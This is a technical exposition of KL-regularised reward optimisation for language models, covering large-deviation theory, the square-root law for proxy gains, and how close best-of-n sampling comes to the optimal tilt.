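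With more tosses, the uncorrected estimate overstates the probability by a larger factor, but its error in the rate per toss shrinks. For at least 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the estimate is too high by a factor of about 21. The true value of −(1/m) · log P is 0.085 nats per toss, much closer to 0.0823 than the 0.101 for 100 tosses. The frontier doesn't need the correction because it uses the least KL, not the probability.

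### What a rare batch looks like

While Cramér's theorem concerns the average of the draws, Sanov's theorem describes how often each possible response appears. If the reference policy answers a prompt m times, the chance that the responses appear in roughly the proportions expected under another policy π is about exp(−m · KL(π‖π_ref)). Burenev, Cloete and colleagues (2025), in *An introduction to large deviations with applications in physics*, derive this for a finite set of responses by counting sequences, and mention that Boltzmann made the same calculation for the energies of gas particles 80 years before Sanov.

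In the three-response example, the policy with probabilities 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40 is 0.158 nats from the reference, so the estimated chance that 100 reference responses contain exactly 25 As, 35 Bs and 40 Cs is exp(−15.8), or about 140 in a billion. The exact probability is about 1.2 in a billion, because the estimate omits a factor that is again well below 1.

Many combinations of responses have the same average reward, and Sanov's theorem gives the likelihood of each. An average of 1.35 could come from 32.5% As, no Bs and 67.5% Cs, at a divergence of 0.681 nats, or from the tilt's shares of 17.9%, 29.2% and 52.9%, at 0.323 nats. By the exponential estimate, the tilt's shares are more than 10¹⁵ times as likely for 100 responses. When an average of 1.35 does occur, the shares are therefore almost always close to the tilt's.

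This is the idea behind the Gibbs conditioning principle. If we draw m responses from the reference policy and keep only the cases where their average reward is at least a, for some a above the policy's mean reward, then the distribution of any one response approaches the tilt with mean reward a as m grows. Yu proves that the KL divergence between the two distributions tends to zero. *Gibbs conditioning principle for log-concave independent random variables* (2025) attributes an early version to Vasicek and a more general one to Csiszár, who showed that any fixed number of the draws also become independent in the limit.

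Another version of the principle, preferred in *A Gibbs Conditional theorem under extreme deviation* (2016), requires the average to equal *a* exactly. It is easy to check on a small case, such as ten draws from the three-response policy whose average is exactly 1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| One of ten draws, given an average of exactly 1 | 0.331 | 0.338 | 0.331 |
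| Tilt with mean 1 | 0.339 | 0.322 | 0.339 |

With ten draws, every probability is already within two percentage points of its value under the tilt. But the draws are not yet independent, because any nine of them determine the tenth.

Dependence of this kind uses up some divergence. Suppose a fair coin is tossed in batches of 100, and only batches with at least 70 heads are kept. The total divergence from the fair coin is log(1/P), or 10.15 nats, where P is the probability of at least 70 heads. In the kept batches, each toss lands heads 70.7% of the time. If the tosses were independent with that same bias, the divergence would be 8.80 nats. The other 1.35 nats come from the dependence between tosses, and this excess becomes negligible per toss as batches grow.

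### What this implies for selecting high scorers

Gibbs conditioning shows that selection can produce a tilt without anyone calculating exp(βr). Someone could generate large batches of responses, keep only the batches with a high average proxy reward, and pick one response at random from each. The picked responses would follow a policy with almost the highest proxy reward possible for its divergence. But the method would be impractical. Even the coin batches with at least 70 heads occur only once in about 25,000 attempts, and the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with batch size.

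Applying a cut-off to single responses takes much less computation, but it does not generally produce a tilt. In the three-response example, discarding every A leaves B with probability 0.6 and C with 0.4. The expected reward is then 1.40 at a divergence of log 2, or 0.693 nats. A tilt with the same divergence has an expected reward of 1.64, and a tilt with an expected reward of 1.40 needs only 0.375 nats. The cut-off is less efficient because it raises the probabilities of B and C by the same factor, although C scores higher. A condition on the batch average allows a few low-scoring responses to remain if others make up for them. Best-of-n also selects single responses, but it compares them with one another instead of with a fixed cut-off, and its distance from the frontier has to be calculated separately.

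Like the tilt, selection by proxy reward alone doesn't change the relative probabilities of responses with equal scores. The most likely way to reach a high average score may therefore be to draw responses that the reward model overrates, if these are common enough among high-scoring responses.

### One response or many

The claims in this section need different assumptions. The relation between the frontier and the rate function holds for a single response to a single prompt. It follows from the earlier result that the penalised objective has a maximum of Λ(β)/β. Multiplied by β, that result is known as a variational formula:

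Λ(β) = sup over π of [βE_π[r] − KL(π‖π_ref)]

Varadhan gives a general version as the duality between KL divergence and the logarithm of an exponential average. The formula does not require tokens to be independent or rely on a limit of long responses or many samples, so a developer can use the frontier for a ten-token answer as well as for a long essay.

The probability estimate assumes many independent draws, such as a large number of independent responses to the same prompt. Each token within a response depends on those before it, so theorems that treat one long response as the large sample need further assumptions about the tokens and the reward.

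For a single response, the rate function gives only an upper bound, P(r ≥ a) ≤ exp(−I(a)), which can be far from the true probability. In the three-response example, the bound at a reward of 1.35 is exp(−0.323) ≈ 0.72, but the reference policy reaches that reward only by answering C, which it does with probability 0.20. The reference policy may therefore reach the expected reward of a frontier policy at K nats much less often than once in exp(K) responses. The exponential estimate becomes accurate, in the exponent, only for the average reward of a large batch. For large m, the probability that m reference responses average at least the frontier policy's expected reward is about exp(−mK).

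## How much proxy reward does each nat buy?

Each extra nat of budget adds less proxy reward than the last. How fast the returns fall depends on how the proxy reward varies among the reference policy's responses. If it follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the largest possible gain from a budget of K nats is σ√(2K), so the first nat adds 1.41σ and the tenth adds 0.23σ. With other distributions, the largest possible gain can grow almost linearly with K or level off after a few nats.

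### The slope of the frontier

As before, a tilt of strength β has an expected reward of Λ′(β) and costs βΛ′(β) − Λ(β) nats. Its proxy gain is therefore Λ′(β) − Λ′(0), and the slope of the frontier at that point is the penalty coefficient:

G′(K) = 1/β

The slope falls as the budget grows because a larger budget requires a larger β. The average gain per nat, G(K)/K, is therefore higher than the marginal gain, and using it to predict the gain from the next nat would give too high an estimate.

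The penalty coefficient is thus the amount of reward subtracted per nat of divergence, and the best policy diverges until a further nat would add less reward than that. In the three-response example, the best policy diverges by 0.323 nats with a coefficient of 1 and by 0.915 nats with a coefficient of 0.5. The additional 0.592 nats add 0.414 of reward, or 0.70 per nat, which lies between the two coefficients.

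A very small coefficient on the divergence penalty hardly restrains training. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* used a coefficient of 0.001, so 100 nats of divergence subtracted only 0.1 points from the reward. The reward was on a log-odds scale: if one response scores a point higher than another, the predicted chance that people prefer it is 73%. The paper suggests that the penalty might have been unnecessary.

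### The square-root law for small budgets

When the budget is small, the frontier depends mainly on the variance of the reward. Lam (2013) proves this in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, which studies errors in simulations. There, the budget limits how wrong a model's assumptions may be, and the frontier gives the worst resulting error in a prediction, such as a customer's waiting time.

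The proof expands Λ around β = 0:

Λ(β) = μβ + σ²β²/2 + κ₃β³/6 + …

The first two coefficients contain the mean μ and the variance σ² of the reward under the reference policy. The third contains κ₃, the third cumulant, which is the average of (r − μ)³. It is positive when the distribution has a longer tail on the high side. Substituting this series into the formulas for gain and cost gives

gain = σ²β + κ₃β²/2 + …

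cost = σ²β²/2 + κ₃β³/3 + …

To leading order, the gain is proportional to the tilt strength and the cost to its square. Setting the cost equal to K gives β ≈ √(2K)/σ, and the gain is then σ√(2K). Keeping the next term in each series gives β ≈ √(2K)/σ − 2κ₃K/(3σ⁴), and the frontier becomes

G(K) ≈ σ√(2K) + κ₃K/(3σ²)

The first hundredth of a nat can therefore raise the expected proxy reward by about 0.14σ, a tenth of what the square-root law gives for a full nat. The skewness term raises the frontier when unusually good responses lie further from the mean than unusually bad ones. Lam also gives the formula for the lowest expected reward within the budget, in which the first term changes sign and the second does not. With positive skewness, a policy can therefore gain more than it can lose for the same divergence.

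In the three-response example, σ² is 0.61 and κ₃ is 0.276. At 0.053 nats, the exact gain is 0.261. The square root alone gives 0.254, and adding the correction gives 0.262. At 0.323 nats, the exact gain is 0.650, the square root alone gives 0.628, and the corrected formula overshoots to 0.676. At 1.61 nats, even the square root alone gives 1.40, above the maximum possible gain of 1.30.

The skewness, κ₃/σ³, roughly indicates where the square-root approximation starts to fail. The correction is less than a tenth of the main term as long as K is below 0.18 divided by the squared skewness. In the example, this limit is about 0.54 nats. If 1% of responses earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the skewness is 9.8 and the limit is less than 0.002 nats.

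### Four exact frontiers

For some reward distributions, the frontier can be worked out at every budget. The table gives the gain in standard deviations of the reward under the reference policy.

| Reward distribution | First nat | Second nat | Tenth nat | Total after 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.41 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 4.47 |
| Exponential | 2.15 | 1.36 | 1.08 | 12.61 |
| Uniform | 1.26 | 0.30 | 0.0001 | 1.73 |
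| Pass/fail, 1% pass rate | 3.49 | 2.25 | 0 | 9.95 |

For a Gaussian reward, the series for Λ stops after the σ² term, so G(K) = σ√(2K) holds exactly at any budget. Tilting shifts the distribution to the right by σ²β without changing its width. Doubling the gain takes four times the budget. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* derives the corresponding marginal gain per nat, σ/√(2K), for Gaussian losses. After 2 nats, for example, the marginal gain is 0.5σ per nat.

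An exponential reward with mean 1 has density exp(−r) for positive r. Multiplying by exp(βr) gives another exponential distribution, with mean 1/(1 − β), provided β is less than 1. The gain is G = β/(1 − β), and the cost is

K = G − log(1 + G)

The logarithm grows slowly, so the frontier is close to a straight line at large budgets. Its slope is 1 + 1/G, so every nat adds more than one unit of reward.

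Solving this equation for G requires a special function, the Lambert W function. *Properties of the entropic risk measure EVaR in relation to selected distributions* (Mishura, Ralchenko and colleagues, 2024) uses it to derive formulas for entropic value-at-risk, a measure of how bad a financial loss could be, under the exponential and several other distributions. Entropic value-at-risk is the lowest value of (K + Λ(β))/β over positive β, where K is the logarithm of one over the risk level. This equals the highest expected reward within K nats, so subtracting the mean from each formula gives the frontier for that distribution. For example, a risk level of 5% corresponds to a budget of 3.0 nats.

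The gamma distribution describes a sum of independent exponential rewards, so its formula shows how the frontier changes as a reward comes to depend on many small contributions. At 10 nats, the gain is 12.6 standard deviations for one exponential reward, 5.9 for a sum of 25 and 5.2 for a sum of 100, compared with 4.5 for a Gaussian. The sum approaches a Gaussian by the central limit theorem, but the gain at a large budget depends on the upper tail, where the approach is slow.

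If each response's score is its percentile among the reference policy's responses, on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward is uniformly distributed under that policy and the gain cannot exceed 0.5. Once the budget K passes about one nat, the expected reward is roughly exp(−(K + 1)) below the maximum, so each further nat removes 63% of the remaining gap. Converting scores to percentiles keeps the order of the responses but can completely change the frontier. The square-root law therefore depends on the scale of the reward as well as on the model.

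For a pass/fail reward, the policy's expected reward is its pass rate. Raising the pass rate from p to q costs

K = q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

The frontier becomes flat at log(1/p), when the policy always passes. For p = 0.01, this takes 4.6 nats. The pass rate rises from 1% to 36% after one nat, 58% after two, 77% after three and 93% after four, and the remaining 0.6 nats raise it to 100%. The square-root law predicts a pass rate of 15% after the first nat.

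These shapes also determine how much the optimal divergence changes with the penalty coefficient. Halving the coefficient quadruples the optimal divergence for a Gaussian reward, but adds only about 0.7 nats for a uniform reward once the tilt is strong. For the exponential reward, lowering the coefficient from 1.10 to 1.05 raises the optimal divergence from 7.6 to 17 nats. At 1 or below, there is no optimum, because more divergence always improves the penalised objective. A hard limit on divergence is therefore safer than a fixed coefficient when the frontier is nearly straight.

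### Why no algorithm can beat the bound

Real reward scores rarely follow one of these distributions exactly. Mroueh gives upper bounds that need only a limit on how quickly the exponential average of the reward grows. A reward is sub-Gaussian with parameter τ if, after subtracting its mean μ,

Λ(β) − βμ ≤ β²τ²/2

for every β. The right side is the value for a Gaussian with standard deviation τ. Every policy within K nats has an expected reward of at most (K + Λ(β))/β, so its gain is at most K/β + βτ²/2. This is smallest at β = √(2K)/τ, which gives

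proxy gain ≤ τ√(2K)

A sub-gamma reward can have a heavier upper tail, like that of an exponential distribution. It satisfies a weaker condition with an additional scale parameter c:

Λ(β) − βμ ≤ β²τ²/[2(1 − cβ)], for 0 < β < 1/c

The same argument then gives

proxy gain ≤ τ√(2K) + cK

The exponential reward meets this condition with τ = c = 1. At 10 nats, the bound is 14.5 and the exact frontier is 12.6.

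The proof covers every distribution over responses within K nats of the reference, whether it comes from RL, best-of-n or a future method. The parameters τ and c depend only on the reward and the reference policy, so they are fixed before optimisation begins. A better algorithm can get closer to the upper bound, but raising the bound requires a larger budget, a different reward or a different reference policy. Mroueh suggests looking for a reference policy whose rewards have a heavier upper tail.

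Periodically replacing the reference policy with a snapshot of the trained model, as the *Scaling Up RL* project did, doesn't avoid the bound either. Suppose the reward is Gaussian and training has three stages, each ending 2 nats from the latest reference. If every stage reaches its frontier, the total gain is 6σ. But the three tilts combine into a single tilt three times as strong, so the final policy is 18 nats from the original model, not 6. The original frontier also allows a maximum gain of 6σ at 18 nats.

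The parameter τ is never smaller than the reward's standard deviation and can be much larger. For the pass/fail reward with a 1% pass rate, the standard deviation is 0.099, but the smallest valid τ is 0.327. With that τ, the bound on the gain after one nat is 0.46, and the exact gain is 0.35. The bound equals the exact gain at about 4.5 nats, when the policy passes 99% of the time.

If all rewards lie in an interval of width w, then τ is at most w/2. Mroueh notes that reward models usually produce an unbounded score, so this bound may not apply. Even when the scores have known limits, those limits may be too far apart for the bound to be of much use.

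### Square-root curves in experiments

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* plotted reward against √KL for models of different sizes trained against the same preference model, and found roughly parallel straight lines. The paper took the straight lines as a sign that most of the training involved only small changes to the policy.

Small changes do produce a square root, even when training is inefficient. Suppose training multiplies each response's probability by exp(εh), up to normalisation, where h is some property of the response and ε is small. The reward then rises by about ε times the covariance of r and h, while the KL is about ε² times half the variance of h. Eliminating ε gives

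proxy gain ≈ ρσ√(2K)

where ρ is the correlation between h and the proxy reward under the reference policy. The tilt has h = r and ρ = 1. A method with ρ = 0.5 also produces a straight line against √KL, but it rises half as steeply, and the tilt could earn the same reward with a quarter of the divergence. To judge efficiency, one must therefore compare the slope of the line with σ√2. Its straightness alone is not enough.

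With Gaussian rewards, the maximum proxy gain grows with the square root of the divergence budget, however large the budget, so a straight line also doesn't prove that the changes were small.

Mroueh's bound partly confirms the paper's guess that the square-root line might be an upper limit on reward. If rewards are sub-Gaussian, a square-root limit exists, but it is τ√(2K), and a particular training run may fall well below it. If rewards have an exponential upper tail, the limit can be much closer to linear in KL.

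Aouad and colleagues offer a simple explanation of the square root. In their model, each response's true reward is an independent draw from the same Gaussian distribution, and the reference policy chooses among responses without regard to reward. Any policy within K nats of the reference then gains at most σ√(2K), by essentially the same argument as Mroueh's. This explains the observed curves to the extent that the Gaussian assumption is reasonable. Their experiments mainly tested a different prediction, about how reward depends on the amount of preference data.

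Measured proxy scores follow a square-root curve only approximately. Gao and colleagues found that the scores eventually grew roughly in proportion to √KL under both RL and best-of-n. The best-of-n curve looked straight when plotted against √KL, but a straight line through the origin did not fit it well. The curved formulas they tried instead systematically underestimated proxy scores at higher KL. Skewness or a non-Gaussian tail could cause such departures, but Gao and colleagues did not explain the behaviour of the proxy scores.

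Other experiments are too noisy to show the frontier's shape. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the penalty coefficient in summarisation and dialogue tasks and plotted the final reward against KL. The reward did not rise steadily with KL, which the paper attributes to noise in training. The frontier cannot fall as the KL budget grows, because a larger budget still permits every policy that a smaller one did.

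The σ used to compare an experiment with the frontier should measure only the variation in reward among responses to the same prompt, because the policy cannot choose its prompts. If the rewards on every prompt are Gaussian and the budget limits the average KL, this σ is the root mean square of the standard deviations on the individual prompts. The standard deviation of all scores pooled together also includes differences in average score between prompts, so using it would set the frontier too high and make the training method look less efficient than it is.

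### When to expect a different curve

The upper tail of the reward distribution determines the shape of the frontier at large budgets. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies tails by an exponent θ, where the chance of a reward more extreme than t falls roughly like exp(−t^θ). Moving a policy's typical reward up to t then takes about t^θ nats, so for θ of at least 1 the gain from a KL budget of K nats grows roughly like K^(1/θ). For a Gaussian tail, θ = 2 and the gain grows roughly like the square root of K. For an exponential tail, θ = 1 and the growth is nearly linear. For θ below 1, the tail is heavy and a KL budget no longer limits the expected reward.

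When a reward has a maximum, the gain grows with the square root of the divergence only until the policy approaches that maximum. This matters most for tasks with automatically checked answers. A mixture of easy and hard problems has a smoother frontier than a single problem, because the easy problems reach their maximum reward while the hard ones are still improving.

A sample of the reference policy's scores can suggest which shape to expect, but only up to a certain budget. With Gaussian rewards, the expected reward on the frontier at 6 nats is 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, and about one reference response in 3,700 scores higher than that. At 10 nats, only about one in 260,000 exceeds the expected reward, so a histogram of a thousand scores can look Gaussian without showing whether the distribution is still Gaussian that far into the tail.

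Reweighting the sampled responses has a similar limit. Aouad and colleagues drew 8,192 responses per prompt and approximated the tilt by giving more weight to those with higher scores. The divergence from the equally weighted sample is largest when a single response has all the weight, where it equals log 8,192, or 9.0 nats. A frontier estimated this way must therefore stop rising by that point, even if the true frontier continues to rise.

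## How close does best-of-n come to the limit?

For Gaussian rewards, best-of-n achieves 91% to 94% of the largest proxy gain possible at its KL divergence, for n between 2 and 1,000. For exponential rewards it achieves only 66% to 80%, and for pass/fail rewards it achieves the maximum. The method is the same in each case because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, but the shortfall depends on how far apart the top scores are.

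### The density ratio and its KL

Let u be a response's quantile, meaning the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher. Suppose that every response has a different reward and a tiny probability. Under the reference policy, u is then uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has a quantile below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density n·u^(n−1), and since the density under the reference policy is 1, this is also the density ratio:

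π(y)/π_ref(y) = n · u(y)^(n−1)

With n = 4, the top response becomes four times as likely and the median response half as likely. Responses above roughly the 63rd percentile become more likely, and those below it become less likely. No response can become more than n times as likely, however high its reward.

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the responses that best-of-n returns, or log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so

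KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence is therefore 0.193 nats for best-of-2, 0.636 for best-of-4 and 3.615 for best-of-100. For large n, it is close to log n − 1, so each further nat takes about e times as many draws. Reaching 6 nats takes about 1,100 draws per answer, and reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000.

### Where the formula overstates the divergence

Many papers, including Gao and colleagues' paper on overoptimization, treated this formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound and that its error can grow without limit.

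The paper's simplest example has two equally likely responses with rewards 0 and 1. Best-of-n returns the worse one only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. The divergence from the original policy can never exceed log 2, or 0.693 nats, which is its value when the policy always gives the better response, but the formula keeps rising with n. The table also includes an estimator the paper proposes.

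| n | Formula | True KL | Proposed estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.131 | 0.179 |
| 4 | 0.636 | 0.459 | 0.499 |
| 10 | 1.403 | 0.685 | 0.687 |
| 100 | 3.615 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The better response occupies every quantile from 0.5 to 1. Best-of-n favours the upper end of this range, and the formula counts that preference as divergence even though every quantile in the range stands for the same response. Mroueh turns this idea into a general proof. One can generate any reward by applying a function to a continuous random number. By the data processing inequality, applying the same function to two distributions cannot increase the KL divergence between them. The formula is exact for the continuous numbers, so it is an upper bound for the responses. It is exact for the responses too if each has its own reward and the reward's cumulative distribution is continuous and strictly increasing.

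Beirami and colleagues also bound the error. If c is the probability that two independent draws from the reference policy are identical, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)c. For a long answer with c equal to one in a million, the error at n = 100 is at most 0.02 nats. But if the best response has reference probability p and n is much larger than 1/p, the formula is too high by at least about log(np) − 1.

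Short factual answers are the clearest case where the formula may be loose. In the paper's test of Gemma 9B, an open-weight model from Google, on prompts including "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at n of about 20. The test probably exaggerates the problem for ordinary reward models, because the reward was the response's own likelihood under the reference model, so the highest-scoring response was also the most common. But the pattern was similar in a second test that rewarded short answers.

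The proposed estimator needs only ε, the reference probability of the response that best-of-n returned. Let s = 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, the chance that this response turns up at least once in n draws. The estimate is

(1 − s) · [log n + (n − 1) · log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + s · log(s/ε)

averaged over returned responses. When nε is tiny, s is close to 0 and the estimate reduces to the old formula. When nε is large, s is close to 1 and the estimate approaches log(1/ε), the divergence of a policy that always gives this response. The estimate never exceeds the old formula. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that its average never falls below the true KL, which held in tens of thousands of random numerical tests but which they did not prove.

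The KL estimate can be noisy when the best response is very rare. One of the paper's examples has five responses, the best with probability 1 in 10,000 and the other four equally likely. At n = 100, best-of-n almost always returns the second-best response, and the true KL is about 1.4 nats, while the formula gives 3.6. The true KL then climbs towards 9.2 nats as n passes 10,000 and the best response starts to appear. Between those two values of n, the estimate from a single run depends heavily on whether the best response appeared in that run.

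Ties between different texts have the same effect as repeated responses, because selection by reward treats a tied group as a single response. For example, if a model never writes the same proof twice, c is practically zero, but the formula still overstates the divergence when a checker gives every correct proof a reward of 1. The estimator has to use the probability of the whole tied group rather than that of a single text.

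The formula overestimates KL, so published plots that use it make best-of-n look less efficient than it is. In the running three-response example, best-of-2 returns A, B and C with probabilities 0.25, 0.39 and 0.36. Its proxy gain is 0.410 and its true KL is 0.141 nats. The frontier at 0.141 nats is 0.428, so best-of-2 achieves 96% of the maximum gain. With the formula's 0.193 nats, the frontier would be 0.502 and best-of-2 would appear to achieve only 82%.

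If best-of-n has the lower KL in a comparison that uses the formula, its true KL is also lower, because the formula gives an upper bound. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) trained a model to generate molecules tilted towards a chosen property, then looked for the smallest n at which best-of-n matched its results. For strong tilts, even the upper bound on best-of-n's KL was below the trained model's KL, but best-of-n had to generate n molecules for each one it kept.

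### Best-of-n against the frontier

The formula is exact for continuous rewards. The proxy gain of best-of-n is the expected maximum of n draws minus the mean. For an exponential reward with mean 1, this gain is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The table compares these gains, in standard deviations, with the frontier at the same KL.

| n | KL (nats) | Gaussian: best-of-n | Gaussian: frontier | Share | Exponential: best-of-n | Exponential: frontier | Share |
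|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.564 | 0.622 | 91% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 66% |
| 4 | 0.636 | 1.029 | 1.128 | 91% | 1.08 | 1.59 | 68% |
| 10 | 1.403 | 1.539 | 1.675 | 92% | 1.93 | 2.71 | 71% |
| 100 | 3.615 | 2.508 | 2.689 | 93% | 4.19 | 5.48 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 5.909 | 3.241 | 3.438 | 94% | 6.49 | 8.12 | 80% |

With Gaussian rewards, a tilt could match the gain of best-of-100 using 3.14 nats of KL divergence, 0.47 fewer than best-of-100 uses. With exponential rewards, a tilt would need 2.54 nats, 1.07 fewer than best-of-100. The difference equals the KL divergence of best-of-n from the tilt with the same expected reward, by the same identity that shows the tilt is optimal.

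Best-of-n's share of the maximum gain rises with n in both cases, but for exponential rewards the absolute shortfall also rises, from 0.26 at n = 2 to 1.63 at n = 1,000.

### Why the upper tail decides the loss

A tilt's log-ratio rises linearly with reward. The log-ratio of best-of-n is log n + (n − 1) · log u, which levels off at log n for the highest rewards because u cannot exceed 1. This hardly matters if the best responses all have nearly the same reward, but if some score far above the rest, best-of-n doesn't favour them enough.

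When rewards are exponentially distributed, best-of-100 multiplies the probability of a response with reward 5 by about 51 and that of a response with reward 10 by about 100. The tilt with the same KL divergence multiplies these probabilities by 11 and 727. As a result, 21% of the tilt's responses score above 10, compared with less than 0.5% for best-of-100.

The tilt produces low scores as well as these high ones. About 14% of its responses have a reward below 1, whereas best-of-100 almost never returns such a response. The standard deviation of the reward is 6.5 under the tilt and 1.3 under best-of-100. Someone who cares about the worst answers as well as the average might therefore prefer best-of-n here, even though it is far from the frontier.

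For Gaussian rewards, the contrast is milder. The tilted distribution keeps a standard deviation of 1, while the best-of-100 distribution has one of about 0.43. Extreme scores are so rare that under-weighting them reduces the gain only slightly.

The expected reward of best-of-n grows at the same rate as the limit for both Gaussian and exponential rewards. Zhang and colleagues show that for a reward with tail exponent θ (2 for Gaussian, 1 for exponential), this expected reward grows at most like (log n)^(1/θ). Since the KL is close to log n − 1, this is the same power of the budget as on the frontier when θ is at least 1. For heavier tails, the frontier is infinite at any positive budget, while best-of-n still has a finite gain. Whether that is a weakness depends on whether the extreme scores reflect real quality.

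Best-of-n can fall further short of the limit when a developer caps the average KL over many prompts. With continuous rewards, its KL is the same on every prompt, whereas the optimal policy diverges more where rewards vary more. Suppose two prompts are equally common and have Gaussian rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. Best-of-4 gains 0.772 on average, while the maximum for the same average KL is 0.892. It therefore achieves 87% of the maximum gain, compared with 91% on either prompt alone. Using a larger n on the first prompt than on the second would recover some of the difference.

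### Pass/fail rewards

With a pass/fail reward, best-of-n lies exactly on the frontier. If the reference policy passes with probability p, best-of-n passes with probability

q = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When the reward is only pass or fail, all passing responses tie, and so do all failing ones. If best-of-n raises the pass rate from p to q, it therefore multiplies the probability of every passing response by q/p and of every failing one by (1 − q)/(1 − p). A tilt also applies one factor to each reward level, so setting β to the logarithm of the ratio of the passing factor to the failing factor reproduces best-of-n exactly. The true KL of best-of-n is therefore the minimum for that pass rate.

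If the reference policy solves a problem 20% of the time, best-of-4 has a pass rate of 59% and a true KL of 0.365 nats. The standard formula gives a KL of 0.636 nats, at which the frontier's pass rate is 72%. A plot based on the formula would therefore show best-of-4 13 percentage points below the frontier, when it is actually on it. Such errors matter most for mathematics and programming tasks, where developers often draw many samples and check them automatically.

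The equality holds for each problem separately, but a fixed n does not correspond to a fixed β across problems of different difficulty. Best-of-4 has β = 2.71 on a problem with a 50% pass rate and β = 1.40 on one with a 1% pass rate, so it diverges too much on the easier problem when the budget limits average divergence. If the two problems are equally common, best-of-4 still achieves about 98% of the largest gain possible at the same average divergence.

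### Win rate as the reward

Many evaluations report a win rate instead of an average score. The win rate is the probability that a response from the new policy beats one from the reference policy, with ties counted as half a win. If ties never occur, a response with quantile u wins with probability u, so the win rate is the expected quantile. Best-of-n loses only when the single reference response is the best of all n + 1 draws, so its win rate is n/(n + 1).

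Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, worked out how much higher the win rate could be. Since the win rate is the expected value of u, the best policy for a given KL is a tilt with u in place of the reward:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(c · u(y))

They prove that its win rate is 1/(1 − e^(−c)) − 1/c and its KL is c times the win rate minus log[(e^c − 1)/c]. Setting this KL equal to that of best-of-n determines c.

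Best-of-2 has a win rate of 0.667, compared with an optimum of 0.676 at the same KL. For n = 4, the figures are 0.800 and 0.804, and for n = 10 they are 0.9091 and 0.9095. Gui and colleagues find that the gap in win rate is largest at n = 2 and always below one percentage point. In their published abstract, they call best-of-n Pareto-optimal, meaning that no policy has a higher win rate without a higher KL. Best-of-n falls slightly short of this for every n above 1, so the paper's phrase "essentially optimal" is more accurate.

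Best-of-n comes close to the limit at large n because almost all returned responses come from near the top of the ranking. There, log u is approximately u − 1, so the log-ratio of best-of-n is nearly linear in u, as the optimal tilt requires. Averaging over prompts causes no further loss. The quantile is uniformly distributed on every prompt, so the best way to divide an average budget is to give every prompt the same divergence.

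The proof assumes that rewards are continuous and that no two responses have the same reward. Gui and colleagues argue that this assumption is mild, because a language model has a vast number of possible responses. Beirami and colleagues show that without it, the win rate is at most n/(n + 1) and falls short of that value by at most (n − 1)c/2, where c is again the chance that two reference responses are identical. In their two-response example, the win rate never exceeds 0.75, but no policy within log 2 nats of the reference does better.

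They also examine three responses with reference probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, from worst to best. Best-of-2 returns the best response 19% of the time, while the optimal tilt at the same KL returns it 24% of the time. The win rates of the two methods are still close, at 0.626 and 0.632. So at a small budget, a method can have a near-optimal win rate and still behave noticeably differently from the optimal tilt.

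The theorem also requires that the judge and the selector use the same ranking. If best-of-n selects with a reward model but people judge the result, the win rate can be well below n/(n + 1).

### Which measure of reward to use

Stretching or compressing parts of the reward scale doesn't change which response best-of-n picks, so its KL stays the same. But the rescaling can change best-of-n's gain from 66% to nearly 100% of the maximum possible at that KL. Whether best-of-n is efficient therefore depends on whether the distances between scores are meaningful.

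Gui and colleagues argue for win rate because preference comparisons reveal only which of two responses is better. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, agree, and doubt that a numerical true reward exists when nobody observes one. They note that the choice between expected reward and win rate doesn't matter for pass/fail rewards, because the two are equal up to a constant factor.

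The argument for using the scores themselves is that a large win is sometimes worth more than a narrow one. Gui and colleagues accept this for properties with an absolute scale, such as a measured chemical property or money earned. Reward models trained on comparisons are an intermediate case. Their scores are usually on a log-odds scale, but that scale comes from an assumed statistical model, and it is least certain for the extreme scores that determine the frontier at large budgets.

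RL can also optimise win rate. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2024) replaces each reward with its quantile u among reference responses to the same prompt, then runs standard KL-penalised RL. The optimal policy for this objective is the tilt in u. RL on raw scores has a different optimum, so at the same KL, best-of-n can have a higher win rate than even a policy perfectly trained on raw scores, but a lower expected score.

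### Saving nats or saving draws

Best-of-n achieves a large proxy gain for its divergence, but it takes a lot of computation. An alternative, which Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat, is to keep drawing responses until one passes a fixed reward threshold. If a share w of reference responses passes, the method needs 1/w draws on average, diverges from the reference by log(1/w) nats and has a win rate of 1 − w/2.

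With w = 0.01, the threshold method needs 100 draws on average, as many as best-of-100. Its win rate is 0.995 against 0.990, but its KL divergence is 4.6 nats instead of 3.6. At the same KL divergence as best-of-2, its win rate is only 0.588, compared with 0.667 for best-of-2. The threshold method is therefore the better choice when computation is limited, and best-of-n is better when the divergence budget is limited.

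Randomizing the number of samples can remove most of best-of-n's remaining loss. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, set the number to one plus a Poisson random variable. For uniformly distributed rewards, which is the win-rate case, this policy uses at most 0.007 nats more divergence than the optimal tilt with the same expected reward, compared with 0.020 nats more for best-of-2. Randomizing also lets a developer choose any divergence, whereas ordinary best-of-n jumps from 0 to 0.193 nats between n = 1 and n = 2.

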